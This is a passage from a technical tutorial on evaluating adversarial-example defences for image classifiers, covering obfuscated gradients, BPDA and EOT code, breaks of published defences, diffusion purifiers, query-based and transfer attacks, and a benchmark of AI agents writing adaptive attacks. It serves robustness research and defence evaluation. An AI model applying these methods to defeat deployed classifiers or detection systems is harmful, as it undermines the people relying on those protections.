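| Without A3 | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| Trained and tested with A3 | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |
| Trained with A3, tested with it switched off | 48.87% | 51.62% | 46.72% |

A3 seems to add 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. As the last row shows, switching A3 off in the trained network removes 8.1 points under PGD, but only 0.7 under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the improvement under AutoAttack therefore comes from training with the module, while at test time the module mainly makes PGD less effective.

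Gonçalves and colleagues report the AutoAttack figures prominently, so readers can see the smaller gain. An evaluator could also test the explanation by making adversarial images with A3 switched off and classifying them with it switched on. If those images fool the full model more often than images PGD makes with A3 on, the module is making adversarial examples harder for PGD to find instead of removing them.

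## How are attacks adapted when gradients are hidden?

Warning signs can show that a model's gradients are misleading, but to build a working attack the evaluator also has to know why. Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds of obfuscated gradients and a remedy for each:

| Kind | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered: the gradient is missing, zero or wrong | rounding, other steps without a useful derivative, numerical instability | BPDA: use a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass |
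| Stochastic: the gradient changes from run to run | random resizing, randomly dropped units | EOT: average the gradient over many random draws |
| Exploding or vanishing: the gradient is enormous or almost zero | a long chain of network passes | reparameterisation: search over a different variable |

Some defences hide their gradients in more than one way, so an adaptive attack may have to combine remedies.

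### A stand-in for the quantiser's derivative

Suppose a defence stores each pixel in three bits. Pixel values from 0 to 1 are then rounded to eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7, ..., 1), and the quantiser is g(x) = round(7x)/7. A pixel of 0.60 becomes round(4.2)/7 = 4/7, or about 0.571. A pixel of 0.61 also becomes 4/7, so the true derivative is zero and no gradient reaches the input pixel.

Over larger distances, the quantiser's output rises about as fast as its input. BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation) makes use of this. It runs the real quantiser forward, but treats its derivative as 1 on the backward pass. PyTorch offers two ways to write it:

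```python
def g(x):
    return torch.round(7 * x) / 7

def quantise(x):                            # short form
    return x + (g(x) - x).detach()

class Quantise(torch.autograd.Function):    # explicit form
    @staticmethod
    def forward(ctx, x):
        return g(x)

    @staticmethod
    def backward(ctx, grad_output):
        return grad_output
```

In the short form, the two `x` terms cancel on the forward pass and leave g(x). On the backward pass, autograd treats the detached bracket as a constant, so the derivative is 1, from the first `x` alone. The attacker calls the explicit form with `Quantise.apply(x)`. Its `backward` method receives the gradient with respect to the quantiser's output and passes it on unchanged. The explicit form returns exactly g(x), while the short form can be off in the last decimal place, which matters only if a later step has a sharp threshold.

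Added to the three-feature classifier, this quantiser turns the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) into (4/7, 3/7, 4/7), which has a margin of 0.50. With the true gradient, FGSM returns the original input at every budget, so the classifier looks perfectly robust. With BPDA, the gradient is (−0.76, 0.38, −0.19). At ε = 0.15, FGSM produces (0.45, 0.55, 0.35), which the quantiser turns into (3/7, 4/7, 2/7). The margin falls to −0.07 and the label flips. Without the quantiser, no change smaller than 0.157 could flip this label, so on this input the defence makes the classifier slightly easier to fool.

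The same example shows why the attacker makes the swap only on the backward pass. Removing the quantiser from both passes would target the unquantised classifier, whose margin at ε = 0.15 is still 0.025, so the attack would appear to fail on an input that fools the real model. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on where the attacker computes it. The layers after the quantiser receive g(x), so the attacker should compute the gradient at g(x), not x. When Athalye and colleagues tried swapping on both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

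The identity function works as a stand-in only if the defence g returns something close to its input. Otherwise, the attacker needs another differentiable function h that resembles g, and can write `h(x) + (g(x) - h(x)).detach()`. The resulting gradients are approximate, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

### Averaging over random draws

If a defence transforms each image at random, a gradient from one draw describes a version of the model that the attacker will probably never meet again. EOT (Expectation over Transformation) follows the average gradient instead. If t is a random transformation, L is the loss and f is the classifier, then

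∇ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ L(f(t_i(x)), y)

where t₁ to t_n are independent draws. In PyTorch, the attacker runs the model n times and averages the input gradients:

```python
def eot_grad(model, x, y, n):
    x = x.detach().clone().requires_grad_(True)
    total = torch.zeros_like(x)
    for _ in range(n):
        loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x), y, reduction="sum")
        total += torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)[0]
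    return total / n
```

If the defence is dropout that stays on at test time, `model.eval()` may turn it off, and the attacker would then be testing an undefended model.

If a pixel's gradient has standard deviation σ across draws, the average of n draws has a standard error of σ/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. Suppose the pixel's gradient averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are roughly normal, one draw gives the correct sign about 54% of the time, 100 draws about 84% and 400 draws about 98%. Computation grows in proportion to n, so a 100-step attack with 20 draws per step needs 2,000 forward and backward passes per image instead of 100. If the attacker makes fresh draws at each step, errors from different steps partly cancel, so a long attack can often work with few draws per step.

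Reusing a fixed set of random draws is a mistake. Xie and colleagues' defence resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size and pads it at a random position, which gives 12,528 combinations. When Xie and colleagues attacked a small fixed set of these combinations, they measured 32.8% accuracy. They called an attack on a much larger set "computationally impossible", but EOT requires only a random sample of the combinations at each step. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the accuracy to zero, counting an attack as successful only if the image fooled the model in all ten runs.

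### Searching over a different variable

Some defences clean an image with a loop that runs a network many times. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the passes. If each pass halves the gradient, 50 passes shrink it to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its size, and if each pass multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 600 million.

Reparameterisation avoids differentiating the loop in the cleaning step g. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then searches over z, and the gradient passes only through the classifier and h. For example, suppose g moves any input to the nearest point on the unit circle in many small steps. Points already on the circle stay where they are, so the attacker can use h(z) = (cos z, sin z) and vary the angle z until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The search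 must also keep h(z) within the perturbation budget around the original input.

### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on the nine ICLR 2018 defences, which argued for white-box robustness without a formal proof. Of the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients, six fell completely and one partly:

| Defence | Obfuscation | Dataset | How the attack worked | Accuracy left |
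|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | shattered, some random | ImageNet | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | shattered | CIFAR-10 | high-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | average of 10 gradients | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | EOT | 0% |
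| PixelDefend | vanishing | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing | MNIST | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | ordinary iterative attack | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | ordinary iterative attack | 15% |

**Thermometer encoding** replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers wrote an attack for these discrete inputs and measured 50% accuracy under it, or 80% with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp in the backward pass, which reduced the accuracy to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it. That 30% is lower than adversarial training achieves alone, probably because the developers had trained the model against their own weak attack.

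**Input transformations** include cropping, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from patches of clean ones. The strongest had kept more than 60% accuracy under earlier attacks. The attackers used EOT for cropping and rescaling, BPDA with the identity function for JPEG and colour reduction, and both for transformations that were random and had no derivative.

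LID detects adversarial examples by measuring how an input lies relative to its neighbours. Its developers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence. LID missed adversarial examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

**Stochastic activation pruning** randomly switches off units in each layer, usually keeping the most active ones. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. The successful attack averaged ten gradients per step and also needed a fix for a division by near-zero numbers that made the gradients explode.

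PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use a generative model to move an image towards natural-looking ones before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy and dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical. BPDA made that attack possible by skipping the generative model on the backward pass.

Defense-GAN replaces the image with the closest one its generator can produce. Reparameterisation suits this design because the attacker can search over the generator's inputs, and this search did find adversarial images among its outputs. A perfect version of the defence would have left those images unchanged, and the classifier would have misclassified them. The real one finds the closest image only approximately, and its errors made the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images, so Defense-GAN's resistance on the other 55% comes from its inaccuracy rather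 than the principle behind it.

Both forms of adversarial training were as robust as their developers claimed. Mądry and colleagues' model kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, close to the 44% that AutoAttack later measured. The claim for cascade adversarial training, which trains one model on adversarial examples made for another, was only 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015. Mądry and colleagues' method keeps more than 70% at the same ε.

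### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

Defenders responded to these results, and by 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack by their own developers, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen such defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the measured accuracy of all of them without needing new techniques. Many of the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

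One of the thirteen defenses was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the input can switch on different units, so the loss is a series of small plateaus separated by jumps, and the gradient describes only the current one. The developers had measured 50.0% robust accuracy when they combined the defense with adversarial training.

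Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, but the loss jumped about without rising reliably. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step, with noise about as large as the perturbation budget. Averaging over this noise smooths out the plateaus of the deterministic defence, much as EOT smooths out a random one. After 100 steps, or two million gradients per image, robust accuracy was 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives far higher robust accuracy, so the defence had cancelled the benefit of that training.

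Averaging was not enough against the detector in *The Odds are Odd*, which adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift more than they would for a normal image. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples, and they had already tested it with PGD and EOT. Tramèr and colleagues found that the remaining problem was the attack's loss function. The detector catches examples from both PGD, which makes the model abnormally confident in the wrong class, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which stops so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes the label.

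Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose an ordinary image x_t from another class and searched for a perturbed image x′ with the same logits, by minimising ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖². The detector caught 17% of these images, or 10% in a version that used ten types of noise. When they averaged this loss over the noise, the detector caught none.

A defence's complexity can also hide simple faults. One generative classifier combined three networks, four scores and a detector, and relied heavily on random sampling. Its scores varied so much that it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could fool it by submitting the same image repeatedly. Another defence computed log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing that step was enough to break the defence.

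No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that the evaluator must work out what each defence depends on. They advise starting with plain gradient descent on the whole system, adding complexity only when that fails, and choosing a loss that is high only when the attack is succeeding.

Adversarial training has held up better than most alternatives, but it lowers accuracy on clean images and gives only narrow protection. It also scales poorly to large models, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

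### The dispute over diffusion purifiers

The most persistent disagreement concerns purification, in which a separate model cleans the image before an ordinary classifier sees it. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were early versions. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022) revived the idea with DiffPure. DiffPure adds random noise to the image to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise step by step.

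This design combines all the difficulties described above. The gradient has to pass through dozens of runs of a large network, so it may vanish or explode, and every run adds randomness. Storing all the intermediate results also takes more memory than most graphics cards have.

BPDA with the identity function gives a poor gradient for diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how purifiers change clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change an image, so the identity is a reasonable approximation. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even when there is no adversarial perturbation to remove.

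Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the cleaning process. They tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, BPDA combined with EOT, and an attack that distorts the image's geometry. They reported large gains over adversarial training and earlier purifiers, with a robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10. They acknowledged that DiffPure was too slow for real-time use and could not handle changes in colour.

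The adjoint method gives the exact gradient in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether attacks developed for adversarially trained models were the right test for this defense. They used fewer denoising steps when calculating the gradient, so that the process fitted in memory and they could differentiate it directly. This only approximates the gradient of the full process, but *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which describes another purifier, reports that Lee and Kim found the approximation more damaging than the adjoint gradient, and uses it for that reason.

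*ADBM* (2024) shows that DiffPure's robust accuracy fell as attacks improved, from 71.29% to 51.13% under Lee and Kim's method and then to 45.83% under PGD with the full gradient, more steps and many EOT samples. The full gradient fits in memory with checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others on the backward pass. The recomputation has to use the same random noise as the original run, or the gradient will be wrong. PyTorch's checkpoint function restores the random state by default.

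DiffPure now scores about two points above Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model and far below the best adversarially trained network, which scores 73.71%. DiffPure still has the advantage of working without retraining the classifier.

It is also unclear how much of the remaining robustness comes from removing perturbations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests diffusion purifiers against an attacker who knows the random draws in advance. The purifiers showed little ability to remove perturbations under this attack, so the paper attributes most of their robustness to randomness that keeps the attacker from finding an effective attack direction.

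Randomness can be a legitimate defence because an attacker wouldn't normally know the random draws, but it protects poorly against repeated attempts. If an adversarial image fools the system on 30% of draws, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten submissions will succeed.

*DiffAttack* (2023) reports that a short cleaning process is easier to differentiate and therefore easier to attack, while a long one adds so much noise that the classifier makes more mistakes on clean images. A moderate length gave the highest robust accuracy. Part of that advantage may come from the gradient being hard to compute, which a better attack could overcome.

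In 2025 Kassis and colleagues reported further gradient errors in earlier evaluations and introduced the DiffBreak attack. According to *TARO* (2026), DiffBreak makes smooth, large-scale changes that resemble natural variation, so a purifier tends to leave them in. The attack reduced the robust accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers, one of them a version of DiffPure, to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This shows that purification can fail completely against changes that still look natural, but not that DiffPure's robust accuracy is zero at 8/255, because DiffBreak limits perceived difference instead of a norm.

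*TARO* presents a new purifier that remained much more robust under DiffBreak. The purifier also resisted adversarial images made on DiffPure, but this is weak evidence because adversarial images made for one model often fail on another. Both tests use an attack designed for other purifiers, and the history of this field suggests waiting for one designed for TARO before relying on these results.

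### The best case for compression

Compression can clean an image with much less computation. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested purifiers that compress and then reconstruct each image before a ResNet-50 classifies it. Some were ordinary codecs such as JPEG, and others were neural networks. Their main claim is that robustness depends on realism, or how closely the reconstructions resemble natural photographs. For example, when a realistic compressor loses the exact texture of leaves, it generates plausible new leaves, which may cover up the attacker's changes.

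They ran several attacks on ImageNet, mostly with ten PGD steps. At 4/255, accuracy was:

| Attack | Hyperprior (neural, low realism) | JPEG | CRDR (neural, high realism) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73% | 70.30% | 61.72% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 48.76% | 65.68% | 59.80% |
| PGD through the purifier | 78.84% | 8.72% | 35.88% |
| BPDA with the identity | 10.94% | 18.70% | 56.36% |
| BPDA with a trained imitation | 0.98% | 5.19% | 47.62% |

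The purifier Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. The attack that used its gradients had no effect, while an attack that ignored it cut accuracy to 49%. Replacing the gradients with random noise worked just as well, even with 400 steps. Räber and colleagues then trained a small network to imitate Hyperprior's output and used it as the substitute in BPDA, which cut accuracy to less than 1%.

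CRDR is the defenders' best case. Its true gradients gave a stronger attack than either stand-in, which suggests that they carry useful information. An extra attack, which took gradients from CRDR at a different realism setting, lowered its accuracy only slightly further, to 34.50%. Ten steps is a short attack, however, and more steps made a large difference on a sample of 5,000 images:

| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism, 4/255 | CRDR, high realism, 4/255 | CRDR, high realism, 8/255 |
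|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 6.46% |

Realism still helps under the longer attack. At 4/255, the high-realism version keeps 31% of its ordinary accuracy, while the low-realism version keeps 17%. But the ten-step figures greatly overstate CRDR's robustness. Räber and colleagues compare its ten-step result of 35.88% with 28% and 33% for two adversarially trained networks. After 400 steps, CRDR falls well below both figures, whereas longer attacks usually lower the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by only a few points.

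Räber and colleagues argue that realism doesn't work by masking gradients, because the loss surface is about equally rough at high and low realism. But both versions could still mask gradients to some extent. Both surfaces were about six times as rough as the undefended classifier's, and at 16/255 the trained imitation sometimes gave a stronger attack than the true gradient. The researchers skipped EOT because the compressors aren't random, but averaging over noisy copies broke k-winners-take-all, a deterministic defence with a rough loss, so it would be a natural next attack to try on CRDR.

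Adding CRDR to eleven of the most robust models from RobustBench lowered the accuracy of every one. CRDR may still suit someone who can't retrain a classifier, since it makes classification only about four times slower. The diffusion purifier that Lee and Kim proposed alongside their criticism of earlier evaluations makes classification more than 7,000 times slower. Räber and colleagues point out that Lee and Kim tested this purifier only with the attack that had worked on DiffPure. When Räber and colleagues ran a small test using PGD at 8/255, the purifier's accuracy fell to about 20%.

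### Quantised and spiking networks

Rounding also hides gradients when it isn't intended as a defence. Developers often quantise a network, storing its weights and intermediate values as small integers, so that it can run on a phone or other small device. Rounding the intermediate values blocks the input gradient, but rounding only the weights doesn't, because they are constants during an attack.

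In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a study of language models on such devices, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that the zero gradients give a false sense of security. They explain that attackers easily get around the masking with EOT, gradient-free attacks, or adversarial inputs made on a full-precision model. BPDA is a more direct remedy when the rounding is deterministic. An evaluator can build a floating-point copy with the same rounding, attack it while treating the rounding as the identity on the backward pass, and check the results on the integer model.

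Spiking networks also lack useful gradients. Their units output 1 when an accumulated voltage passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Developers train these networks by substituting a smooth derivative on the backward pass. An attacker can use the same substitute, which amounts to BPDA.

Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked EMS-YOLO, a spiking object detector with an accuracy score of 0.528 on clean images. Ten steps of PGD reduced the score to 0.042, while 100 steps of Auto-PGD, a stronger attack, reduced it only to 0.056. The gradients were probably working despite this apparent sign of obfuscation. The attack's loss was the detector's total confidence, which is an imperfect guide to accuracy, and Auto-PGD did better on that measure, removing 89% of the detections compared with 29% for PGD.

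### Can AI agents write adaptive attacks?

Carlini and Tramèr both argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, and later helped build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models can write them. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published image-classifier defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. For each defence, an AI agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to produce adversarial versions of the images within a fixed budget. The agent succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its ordinary level.

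The agent worked through four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the 51 published defences, ran 31 of them, made 22 differentiable, got FGSM to work on 13, and extended it to an iterative attack on 11, a final success rate of 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the published ones.

Many of the failures were ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Others were failures to adapt the attack. In one case, the agent wrapped a defence in a custom gradient that returned the sum of the input's pixels, which has nothing to do with the loss. When following the gradient didn't lead to adversarial examples, the agent never found the right fix. Even adding a published attack on the defence to the model's context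 made little difference.

The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, reports better results. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published defences, and the best combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. Adaptive attacks can therefore be automated for some defences, though attacks on some of the benchmark's defences had already been published and may have been in the models' training data.

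In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave agents a medical prediction model and written instructions for a security audit, with pseudocode for each attack but no working code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, while the older GPT-4o completed 11. This shows that agents can carry out a standard evaluation reliably, but the instructions had already specified which attacks to use.

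In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new attack algorithms that beat existing methods, but the targets were language models. The AutoAdvExBench figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate how many image-classifier defences current agents could break.

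## What can be done when the model has no usable gradient?

BPDA repairs a network with one awkward layer, because the other layers still pass back a useful gradient. Some targets leave nothing to repair, for one of three reasons:

- The attacker sees a neural network only through its outputs. The gradient exists, but nobody can compute it without the weights, so the attacker has to estimate it from queries.
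- The model is flat almost everywhere, as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers are. Its true gradient is zero, and an accurate estimate would be zero too. The attacker has to take larger steps or search the model's structure.
- The input can't change continuously, because it is a row in a table or a program file. The gradient may be correct and still lead to a point that matches no real record or file.

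An online malware scanner built from decision trees combines all three.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

An attacker who sees the class scores can compute the loss at any input. Central differences then give the slope for one feature at a time:

∂L/∂x_i ≈ (L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i)) / 2h

Here e_i changes only feature i, and h is a small step. Each feature needs two queries. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries and a 100-step attack takes 614,400.

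It is cheaper to measure the slope along a few random directions. If u₁ to u_n are draws from a standard normal distribution, one number per feature, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/n) Σ u_i · (L(x + σu_i) − L(x − σu_i)) / 2σ

This costs 2n queries, whatever the size of the image:

```python
def estimated_grad(loss, x, sigma, n):
    total = torch.zeros_like(x)
    with torch.no_grad():
        for _ in range(n):
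            u = torch.randn_like(x)
            diff = loss(x + sigma * u) - loss(x - sigma * u)
            total += diff.view(-1, *[1] * (x.dim() - 1)) * u
    return total / (2 * sigma * n)
```

The function `loss` returns one value per image, and the result can replace `grad` in the PGD loop.

The estimate is noisy. With d features, the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient is about √(n/(n + d)). For n = 50 on the small colour image, that is 0.13. An L2 step along the estimate therefore raises the loss about 13% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient, but the estimate takes only 1.6% of the queries needed to measure every feature. This advantage disappears as n grows. Using all 6,144 queries on random directions gives a cosine of only 0.71, so an attacker who can make that many would do better to measure every feature.

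### What smoothing buys on a flat model

A decision tree with a single split might return 0 for inputs up to 0.5 and 1 for inputs above it. At an input of 0.45, a central difference with h = 0.01 compares the outputs at 0.44 and 0.46, which are both 0, so the estimated slope is zero.

The random-direction formula estimates something slightly different, namely the slope of the tree's average output under Gaussian noise of width σ. For this tree the average is Φ((x − 0.5)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its slope is the normal density at (x − 0.5)/σ, divided by σ:

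| Noise width σ | Average output at 0.45 | Slope at 0.45 | Chance that a pair of queries differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000003 | 0.00015 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 3.5 | 62% |

Both slopes point towards the threshold, but with the narrow noise an attacker would need millions of queries to detect the slope. Wide noise lets the attacker detect the threshold from a distance.

Smoothing introduces bias, since the attacker is now following the gradient of a function that isn't the model. The smoothed output at 0.45 is 0.31, while the tree returns 0. More seriously, the slope can point the wrong way. Suppose a larger tree returns 1 below 0.30 and between 0.50 and 0.52, and 0 everywhere else. From 0.45, the output changes soonest by moving up 0.05. But with σ = 0.1, the wide region below 0.30 outweighs the narrow one, and the slope is −0.9. An attack with a budget of 0.1 moves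 down to 0.35 and fails. With σ = 0.03, the slope is +2.4 and the same attack succeeds. The attacker can't know these distances in advance, so it makes sense to try several values of σ and test every result on the unsmoothed model.

ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), an early query attack, estimates gradients from small central differences, so it can fail against tree models. On a phishing dataset, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree model, has a robustness index (higher is more robust) of 0.977 under ZOO but only 0.372 under Square Attack. An evaluator who ran only ZOO would have concluded that the model was nearly invulnerable.

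### Random search on the scores

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. The L-infinity version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by +ε or −ε in every colour channel. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation in each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the change only if it reduces the margin between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image.

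The squares start at 5% of the image's area, and the attack halves that share eight times over 10,000 queries. On an image 224 pixels wide, the side falls from 50 pixels to three. The shape matters because a convolutional network's filters process small square patches, and a solid square fills more of them than scattered pixels do. On a ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Changing the same number of pixels in a square took 153 queries with independent signs and 73 with one sign per colour channel.

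Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the attack with Bandits, which estimates gradients, and SignHunter, which searches for the gradient's signs. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The averages below cover successful attacks only, with failure rates in brackets:

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
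| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

On VGG-16 the median number of queries was one, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network at least half the time. These were easy tests, though, because none of the three networks had any defence and ε = 0.05 is about 13/255, more than three times the usual ImageNet budget.

Square Attack is more useful where gradients are misleading. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST model against L-infinity changes, and its gradients are poor under an L2 budget of 2.5. PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% robust accuracy, while one run of Square Attack left 2.4%. On another MNIST defence, clean logit pairing, PGD left 62.4% after a single run and 4.1% after 10,000 restarts, while one run of Square Attack left 6.1%.

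The attack also works on trees because it moves each chosen feature across the full width of the budget, crossing thresholds that a tiny change never reaches. Retraining on its adversarial examples raised the XGBoost model's index from 0.372 to 0.755, about the same as an ordinary random forest's.

Square Attack needs scores, so it doesn't work against a service that returns only a label. It also works less well on randomised models, because if one lucky draw gives a low margin, the attack stores that value and then rejects real improvements that don't beat it. When a network's gradients are sound, Square Attack doesn't use the information in them, which is why it was usually much weaker than AutoAttack's gradient attacks on CIFAR-10.

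### Attacking with labels alone

A label changes only at the decision boundary, so an attacker who sees nothing else has to work there. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed for this setting, looks for the smallest change that fools the model:

1. Start from any misclassified input, for example the original image blended with enough random noise.
2. Use a binary search along the line back to the original to find the boundary.
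3. Try random points close to the boundary. Add up the directions that give a wrong label, subtract those that give the right one, and take the average.
4. Step in that direction, halving the step until the label is still wrong, and return to the binary search.

The average in the third step approximates the direction of the gradient at the boundary. The first iteration uses 100 random points, and the number grows with the square root of the iteration count.

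Choosing the distance δ to these points requires the same compromise as choosing the noise width above. Chen and colleagues prove that the bias disappears as δ shrinks, if the boundary is smooth. But the binary search always stops slightly to one side of the boundary, and if δ is smaller than that gap, nearly every point gets the same label. They therefore divide the current distance from the original input by the number of features and use the result as δ.

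On the one-split tree the binary search does all the work. Starting from 1.0, it locates the threshold to within 0.001 in ten queries.

On 100 ImageNet images, Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the older Boundary Attack, which takes random steps along the boundary and discards those that fail. The target was a ResNet-50, and the table gives the median L2 size of the perturbation:

| Queries | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, targeted | Boundary Attack, targeted |
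|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.75 | 36.86 | 71.99 | 87.49 |
| 5,000 | 2.30 | 31.95 | 38.79 | 82.91 |
| 20,000 | 0.84 | 2.71 | 10.95 | 40.92 |

An L2 size of 0.84 on an image this large is about half a brightness level per pixel value, which nobody would notice. The targeted attack's perturbation was still much larger than that after 20,000 queries. The attack starts from an image of the target class, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it can get trapped in a poor local minimum as it moves toward the original image.

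Masked gradients did little to stop HopSkipJump. Against defensive distillation on MNIST, with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, it succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Against an adversarially trained MNIST model, its success rate was 11.0%, compared with 7.4% for a gradient attack.

Chen and colleagues also tested a model with no gradient, a random forest trained on MNIST images whose pixels had been converted to black or white. When the threshold for white was 0.1, about 96% of the adversarial examples lay within an L2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. This threshold made the attack easy, because raising all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a distance of only 2.8, so an attacker could turn every black pixel white and stay within 3. With a threshold of 0.5, a distance of 3 allows only about 36 pixels to be flipped. HopSkipJump then needed 3,000 queries to reach a median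 distance of 3 and 25,000 to succeed on 99% of images, while Boundary Attack's median distance was still 5 after 25,000 queries.

HopSkipJump struggles when the decision boundary moves. On a defence that takes a majority vote over random copies of the input, its binary search was unstable until Chen and colleagues loosened the tolerance. They also point out that a provider could add an "unknown" class for uncertain inputs, which would withhold answers near the boundary, or could watch for many similar queries. A rate limit alone is less effective. When they wrote, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, enough for a 25,000-query attack in 14 minutes.

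### Borrowing another model's gradient

A transfer attack runs an ordinary gradient attack on a surrogate model and tries the resulting input on the target. The surrogate can be a public network trained for the same task or a substitute the attacker trains on labels obtained from the target. Once the attacker has a surrogate, building the adversarial input sends no suspicious traffic to the target, and checking it takes one query.

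Success rates for transfer attacks vary too much for a single figure to be useful. Transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 worked better than a direct attack against Habibi and colleagues' oscillator network, but transfer mostly failed against the JPEG-compression defence, even though the surrogate there was the same network without the compression. The target's decision boundary is never in exactly the same place as the surrogate's. A transfer attack should therefore use its whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate misclassify the input with high confidence, rather than stop just past the surrogate's boundary as DeepFool does.

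Chen and colleagues note that transfer often depends on a carefully designed surrogate or on some of the target's training data. Defenders can also weaken transfer by training on adversarial examples made for other fixed models. Some attacks combine transfer with queries to the target, using the surrogate's gradient to choose which random directions to query. This saves many queries only when the surrogate and target are similar.

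An attacker can train a small neural network to imitate a tree ensemble's predictions, then attack the network. The network has smooth, sloping boundaries where the trees have steps, so small perturbations that fool the network are especially likely to fail against the ensemble.

### Exact search on tree ensembles

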